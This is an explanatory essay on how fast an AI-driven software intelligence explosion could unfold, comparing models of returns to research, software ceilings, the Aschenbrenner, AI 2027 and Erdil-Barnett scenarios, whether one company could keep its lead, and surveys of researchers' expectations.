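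Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described the ideal case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years they would be infinitely fast. This requires each round to take half as long as the last, but chip factories can't speed up that way.

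Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important round can shrink to almost nothing. He describes a plausible course in which progress starts at a steady rate set by human researchers, then accelerates as machines take over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles at a new, much faster steady rate, and eventually it levels off. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would fit the accelerating phase, and he warns against reading it as a sign that progress is heading for infinity.

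The company scenario requires a very fast rate of progress for long enough, not infinite progress. The generation time still matters a great deal. If training runs take three months, a year has room for four rounds, and each would have to improve software quality about a hundredfold to reach 27 doublings in that year. Monthly rounds would each have to improve it a little less than fivefold, and weekly rounds by about 40%.

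Some rounds are already very short. An agent can take seconds to rewrite the program that manages its tools, then test the result and try again. But that program is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from improving it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Changing the model takes months when it has to be trained from scratch.

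More efficient training can shorten those runs, but the company can't use the same gain for both shorter runs and better models. If it uses half of every gain, measured in doublings, to shorten runs, only half is left for improving models. When capability depends on training in this way, the AI workforce grows half as fast as in the mathematical model, and *r* would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. If the company uses the whole gain for better models, the runs stay as long as they are now. Improvements that need no new training run, such as ways to run the existing model on fewer chips, could avoid part of this trade-off.

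### How much better software can get

The returns to research must fall below 1 at some point, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. A low ceiling on software improvement would stop many explosions before they became very fast. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the loop with *r* = 1.2 in the first table would stop while a doubling still took about six weeks. At *r* = 2, doublings would take only five days by the time the loop stopped.

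A thousandfold improvement is also far less than a decade of recent progress. At one doubling every 4.5 months, software efficiency grows about 100 millionfold in ten years. If only a millionfold improvement were possible, software alone could deliver only about seven and a half years of the company's decade of progress, no matter how fast its researchers worked.

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much more efficiently AI systems could learn. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. The largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times as many, so an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would be an improvement of about nine doublings. No natural example shows that the other 18 of the 27 doublings are possible. The comparison could be off in either direction. A language model knows far more facts than any person,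 but evolution had shaped the brain before it learned anything, and there is no reason to think that the brain is the best possible learner.

Ord lists other ceilings that the loop could reach sooner. The best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best possible software of any kind, and the first automated researchers may be unable to find a better approach than neural networks. The available data may also lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. An explosion could therefore end with AI far above human level in some fields and unimpressive in others.

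Ord also points out that *A* in these models usually measures efficiency, not intelligence, so they describe an explosion of labour. The company could end up with an enormous staff at roughly the level of its first automated researchers. That staff would presumably also work on making its successors more intelligent, which is why Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound. But nobody has a good model of how intelligence would grow, or an agreed unit for measuring it.

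Davidson and Houlden combined an initial speed-up, a value of *r* and a ceiling on software in one model. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of AI progress here includes the progress that normally comes from additional chips. They based the inputs largely on their own judgement, and *r* alone ranged from 0.4 to 3.6.

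Progress might keep accelerating after software reached its limits if better AI earned enough money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where it can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But this loop would be much slower, since it depends on building new factories and data centres.

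## Scenarios that put the parts together

Anyone who writes a full take-off scenario has to answer all of these questions, including those for which nobody has measurements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its take-off numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a slower and broader change in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in 2025.

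| | Aschenbrenner | AI 2027 | Erdil and Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | About 100 million human-equivalents | 30 times the company's human researchers | Spread across the whole economy |
| Speed | 10 times human speed or more, later 100 times | 30 times human speed | No figure |
| Automation | Over 90% of AI research first, all of it a year or so later | All coding first, all AI research a few months later | Much of the general workforce before all of research |
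| Experiments | Same chips, used at least 10 times as well | No growth in training compute | A bottleneck that only more chips can remove |
| Returns | High enough for progress to accelerate | Each step much harder, but research speeds up even more | Software loop probably fades early |
| Result | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year | Faster growth over years or decades |

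### A hundred million automated researchers

Aschenbrenner expected that the chips of about 2027 could do the work of 100 million human researchers, day and night. He suggested that a company could instead run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. He assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At 62,500 tokens an hour, the figure in Chan and colleagues' benchmark, the same chips would do the work of only about 10 million researchers.

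The conclusion depends less on these figures than it seems to. A leading company had a few hundred researchers when he wrote, so he was describing roughly a millionfold increase in research effort, counting the copies' faster-than-human speed. He claimed only a tenfold speed-up from this increase, which corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.17 in the formula for duplicated work, well below the lowest value Greenblatt had come across. With a tenth of the workforce, the same formula would still give a speed-up of about 7.

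His decade also assumes fairly modest progress. He put algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, which compounds to 100,000-fold over a decade. That is about 17 doublings, compared with 27 if software efficiency doubles every four and a half months.

He conceded that several things could slow the process down:

- The chips available for experiments would not multiply along with the researchers. He considered this the most important limit.
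- The last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which could delay the explosion by a couple of years.
- A large training run takes months, so the company could fit only a handful into the year.
- Algorithms can't improve without limit.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the new workforce might only keep progress steady, or an early burst might fade.

Most of his reply concerns experiments. He argued that excellent researchers with unlimited patience could get ten times as much out of each chip by checking the code thoroughly before every run, testing ideas on small models and learning to predict the results. Colleagues at AI companies told him that most projects would need 3 to 10 times less computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only informative experiments.

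Aschenbrenner heard the counterargument he found most compelling from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the leading companies' progress, apparently because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answered that most of them had worked on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods. Both explanations could be true, so the academics are a poor test of what researchers inside a company could do with its existing chips.

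On diminishing returns, he estimated that a leading company's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold in four years while algorithms improved a hundredfold. That gives an *r* of 2, slightly above the highest central estimate in the published studies. He added that even if the feedback loop weakened, a large one-time increase in researchers would still bring several orders of magnitude of progress.

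This last claim is too strong for a loop that fades quickly. Suppose research starts at ten times the normal pace, *λ* is 1 and *r* is 0.7. In the standard model, the first year would produce about three and a half years of progress by his measure. Software would become about 60 times as efficient, not 100,000 times. Fitting a decade of progress into a year requires either returns close to his estimate or a much larger initial speed-up.

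Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the subject. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays after OpenAI fired him.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide take-off into steps between four milestones. A *superhuman coder* matches the best human coder at every coding task in AI research. A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human at the whole job. At either of these milestones, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than any human at AI research, and an *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better at every cognitive task.

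For a company with 1,000 researchers, this means 30,000 agents that do as much work as 900,000 people, about a hundredth of Aschenbrenner's workforce. These superhuman coders would need only 5% of the company's computing power.

The two authors estimate that software progress would be 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder as without AI, and 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast at the later milestones. The first figure is low because the coder writes code about 100 times faster but does little to shorten the wait for experiments or the choice of what to try next. If faster coding were the only gain, coding would have to make up about 80% of the research process to make the whole process five times as fast, so they count other gains too. For instance, companies now run several projects at once so that the chips stay busy while some teams write code. With instant coding, they could put more of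 their chips on the best project.

They then estimate how long human researchers would need for each step without AI's help or any growth in computing power. Going from the coder to the AI researcher would take people about 4 years, unless the first superhuman coder could already do all of the AI researcher's work, which they give a 15% chance. Reaching the superintelligent researcher would take another 19 years, and general superintelligence 95 more.

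Dividing the human time by the speed-up gives the calendar time. Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at 25 times the normal pace and four weeks at 250 times. The pace rises during the step, and in the simulation the two milestones are about four months apart.

The central estimates add up to about 118 years of human research, which AI 2027 fits into the nine months from March to December 2027. The superhuman AI researcher would still need almost five months for ten years of software progress, and only the superintelligent one could do it in about two weeks. On these numbers, a company of fast copies that are only as good as the best people would have to build much better researchers before it could do a decade of research in a month.

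The forecast is far less certain than the story. The 80% interval is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year step and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year step. If superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The authors say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

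### How the two forecasts have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project has since said "more like 75%". If the whole scenario ran at those rates, superintelligence would arrive between late 2028 and mid-2029 instead of December 2027. But the grade covers only the early part of the scenario, when people still did most of the research, so it is little help in judging the later steps that AI is supposed to take.

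The measures also moved at very different speeds. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project said that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than in its AI 2027 scenario, while AI had sped up research less. Part of the shortfall comes from a lower estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 was published before METR released an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. After seeing that result, the group concluded that the research speed-up in late 2025 was about as large as it had originally estimated for early 2025. So AI's help did grow during 2025, but from a lower level than the group had assumed, and the group considers its size very uncertain.

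The group's revised forecast, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. One of the main reasons is that the group now expects AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland's own median for an automated coder, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder, was 2032. He expected AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks in 2035 and superintelligence around 2036. Kokotajlo's medians were 2029 for the coder and 2030 for the expert-level system, and he gave that system about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. These figures seem to predate the group's update of April 2026. Lifland said that recent events, such as the release of Claude Opus 4.6, might make his dates earlier.

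Lifland expects a faster take-off than those dates can suggest. His median dates for the coder and for superintelligence are four years apart, but his median for the time between them is two years. Reaching the coder and then getting from it to superintelligence could each take very long, and adding two such uncertain periods pushes the later median date back by more than the median interval. He gives about a one-in-five chance that the interval lasts more than ten years.

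Lifland thinks a fast explosion, if one happens, will probably come from *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and judge what their results mean. The most important number in his model is how quickly AI systems gain this ability as their general capabilities improve, and he said there was very little public research on it. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with researchers' choices is a start, but it covers only small decisions.

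METR's model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. The automation it predicts is nearly enough, under Amdahl's law, to allow a decade of research in a month. METR deliberately made several conservative assumptions but did not try to forecast the take-off that might follow. METR notes that take-off could be faster than the model suggests if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

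*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives a less formal grade to Aschenbrenner's forecast. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. In his slower variant, AI engineers speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, automation exceeds 90% a year later, and progress is at least ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's staff surveys are compatible with the first stage, but the company picture depends on the later stages, which are still in the future.

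### Broad automation and a weak loop

Erdil and Barnett attribute only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research and development. They attribute about half to giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. AI that could do any job would therefore create far more value in ordinary work than in research.

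A company might still automate its own research first, because a faster loop is worth more to it than the national statistics suggest. So Erdil and Barnett also argue that the loop itself is weak. If research effort were the only input, they would consider a software explosion about as likely as not, but they think experiments are essential too. They point out that, of the software fields they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each multiplying by about 3 to 4 per year.

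They knew of no good estimate of how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research, so they looked at American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights on labour and computing power, that value would limit research effort to about five times its present level, however many AI workers were added. Epoch AI says this limit would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

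The comparison with manufacturing is weak evidence, as Erdil and Barnett partly acknowledge. They call a software explosion unlikely but don't rule it out. Whitfill and Wu's estimates from AI companies' spending are 2.58 and roughly zero, on either side of 0.7. A programmer can replace a wasteful experiment with a better one, whereas a factory worker can't make up for a missing machine. It is still unknown whether AI researchers can keep finding better experiments while their labour grows a thousandfold.

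Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job needs so many different abilities that AI will take over much of the general workforce first. They went through 14 typical tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, which AI researchers don't do. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, although AI had not yet displaced workers on the scale that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first. However, they expected that displacement to come before *full* automation of research, which hasn't happened either.

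A slower take-off could still transform the economy. 80,000 Hours describes GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks and lets companies reinvest the income in more chips. On its default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times as large after 15 years, with 500 billion AI workers. Most of this change is publicly visible and requires new factories, whereas the single-company scenario needs only that company's existing data centres.

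Ramez Naam objects more directly to the company picture, arguing in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the measured feedback from AI to AI research is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller shortfall, since the gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes to about 9% per index point and the threshold is 15%. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on whether the staff's reports are accurate. On that measure, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had made the staff only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same period. Gains that small are possible because such surveys are unreliable.

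A weak loop can also get stronger. Making it 5 to 10 times as strong takes between two and a half and three and a half doublings, and AI's share of the work at Anthropic has been rising much faster than that. But overall progress doesn't rise in proportion to the share of tasks AI does. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion had begun by September 2026, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could begin two years later.

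### One company against the world

Both fast scenarios assume that a leading company can keep much of its progress to itself. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single project could outgrow everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how minds work might be worth more than everything an AI project's rivals knew. He pointed out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans gained vastly more power over the world. An AI system that found such insights could immediately use them to improve itself, and the improved system could find more.

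Hanson replied that a capable mind needs an enormous number of separate skills, tools and pieces of knowledge, and that these usually improve through many small innovations from many places. A project that worked alone would have to make all of these innovations itself, while everyone else could buy, copy and combine what others had found.

He also drew on his research into past accelerations of economic growth, estimating that the world economy doubled every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial age. Hanson thought another such acceleration was possible, but argued that the gains from earlier ones had spread too widely for one small group to overtake the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner reprints these figures to support his own scenario, in which one company's lead could become decisive.

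Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the dispute in 2017, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying any human games. Within days it was stronger than the earlier version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method can quickly overtake accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task, and that people can learn little from success at it about a system that has to do nearly everything.

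Modern language models partly support both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. One general training method produces a wide range of abilities, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the models also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge, and large teams improve them step by step, which is closer to Hanson's view. The company scenario combines the two. The company uses each advance on itself before anyone else can, like Yudkowsky's project, but its progress comes from many workers making small improvements, as in Hanson's economy. It doesn't need one brilliant insight, but the improvements must stay inside the company for long enough.

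Open models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how fast advances spread. In 2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fade, the prediction that the two-year scorecard marks as clearly wrong. In AI 2027, the leading companies are a year or two ahead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. OpenBrain's closest commercial rivals are three to nine months behind it.

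At the present pace, a lag of four months supports Hanson's view, but during a fast take-off it could be a very large lead. If the leading company's software improved at 25 times the normal rate, it would make more than eight years of ordinary progress in four months. A rival could follow the same path four months later and still be far weaker throughout.

The lag could also grow once the acceleration began. The measured lag covers only released models, so it leaves out any that companies keep for themselves. Developers of open models can train on the answers of the best public models, a method known as *distillation*, but this stops working if the best models are no longer public. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion because they would rather use their resources to go faster.

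AI researchers disagree about whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, for instance that it would depend on the company. Twelve of the 25 mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason for secrecy, and ten mentioned the shortage of chips. But ten mentioned the need for revenue and investors as a reason for release, and one start-up founder doubted that companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year could afford to hide their best product.

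Secrets can also leak without a release. Three interviewees mentioned espionage, employees who change jobs, and rivals who make the same discoveries independently. In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model in early 2027 and ends up only a few months behind.

Anyone who obtained the model would still need chips to run it. The estimates of millions of AI workers assume a company with about a million H100 equivalents. A laboratory with a hundredth of the chips could run a hundredth of the copies, and would also have fewer chips for experiments. So the ideas behind an advance can spread within months while most of the AI workers that use them remain with a few large companies.

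### What researchers and forecasters expect

Some early writers thought a take-off might last only hours or days, which they called "foom". The idea came naturally when people imagined AI as a program that could rewrite its own code and start the new version at once, without a long training run. 80,000 Hours reports that few people now consider this plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. Even Aschenbrenner calls an overnight explosion implausible.

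The remaining disagreement is about how long the acceleration would take. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects steady progress and then an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and another that expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots. People in the first camp tend to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and those in the second from economics.

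Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025. The participants included seven researchers from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same even faster, until the process sustains itself without people. They asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

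Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen unreleased systems, but the companies gain from convincing investors that progress will be rapid, and they attract people who believe it. One academic described scepticism as part of university culture.

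The sample can't show what most AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and others through personal recommendations. The question also didn't specify a time period, so someone who expected the process to take 20 years could give the same answer as someone who expected six months.

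Katja Grace and colleagues did ask about time in a larger survey of people who publish on AI. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40% to 60% chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI. The article's author thought the second figure was too low. The results appeared in January 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

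Company leaders have since made bolder claims. Altman said in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It adds that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. By this definition, a singularity could begin with a speed-up of a few per cent.

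The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, and forecasters with strong track records, when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

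A late arrival would not rule out a rapid take-off. The 80,000 Hours article considers it quite likely that progress slows after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to expand, and that AI remains too unreliable at long-term planning to work on its own. Researchers might then remove the last obstacles in the 2030s and set off a fast software loop. By then, the company's AI researchers would have far more chips than in 2027, and there might be many more robots for them to use.
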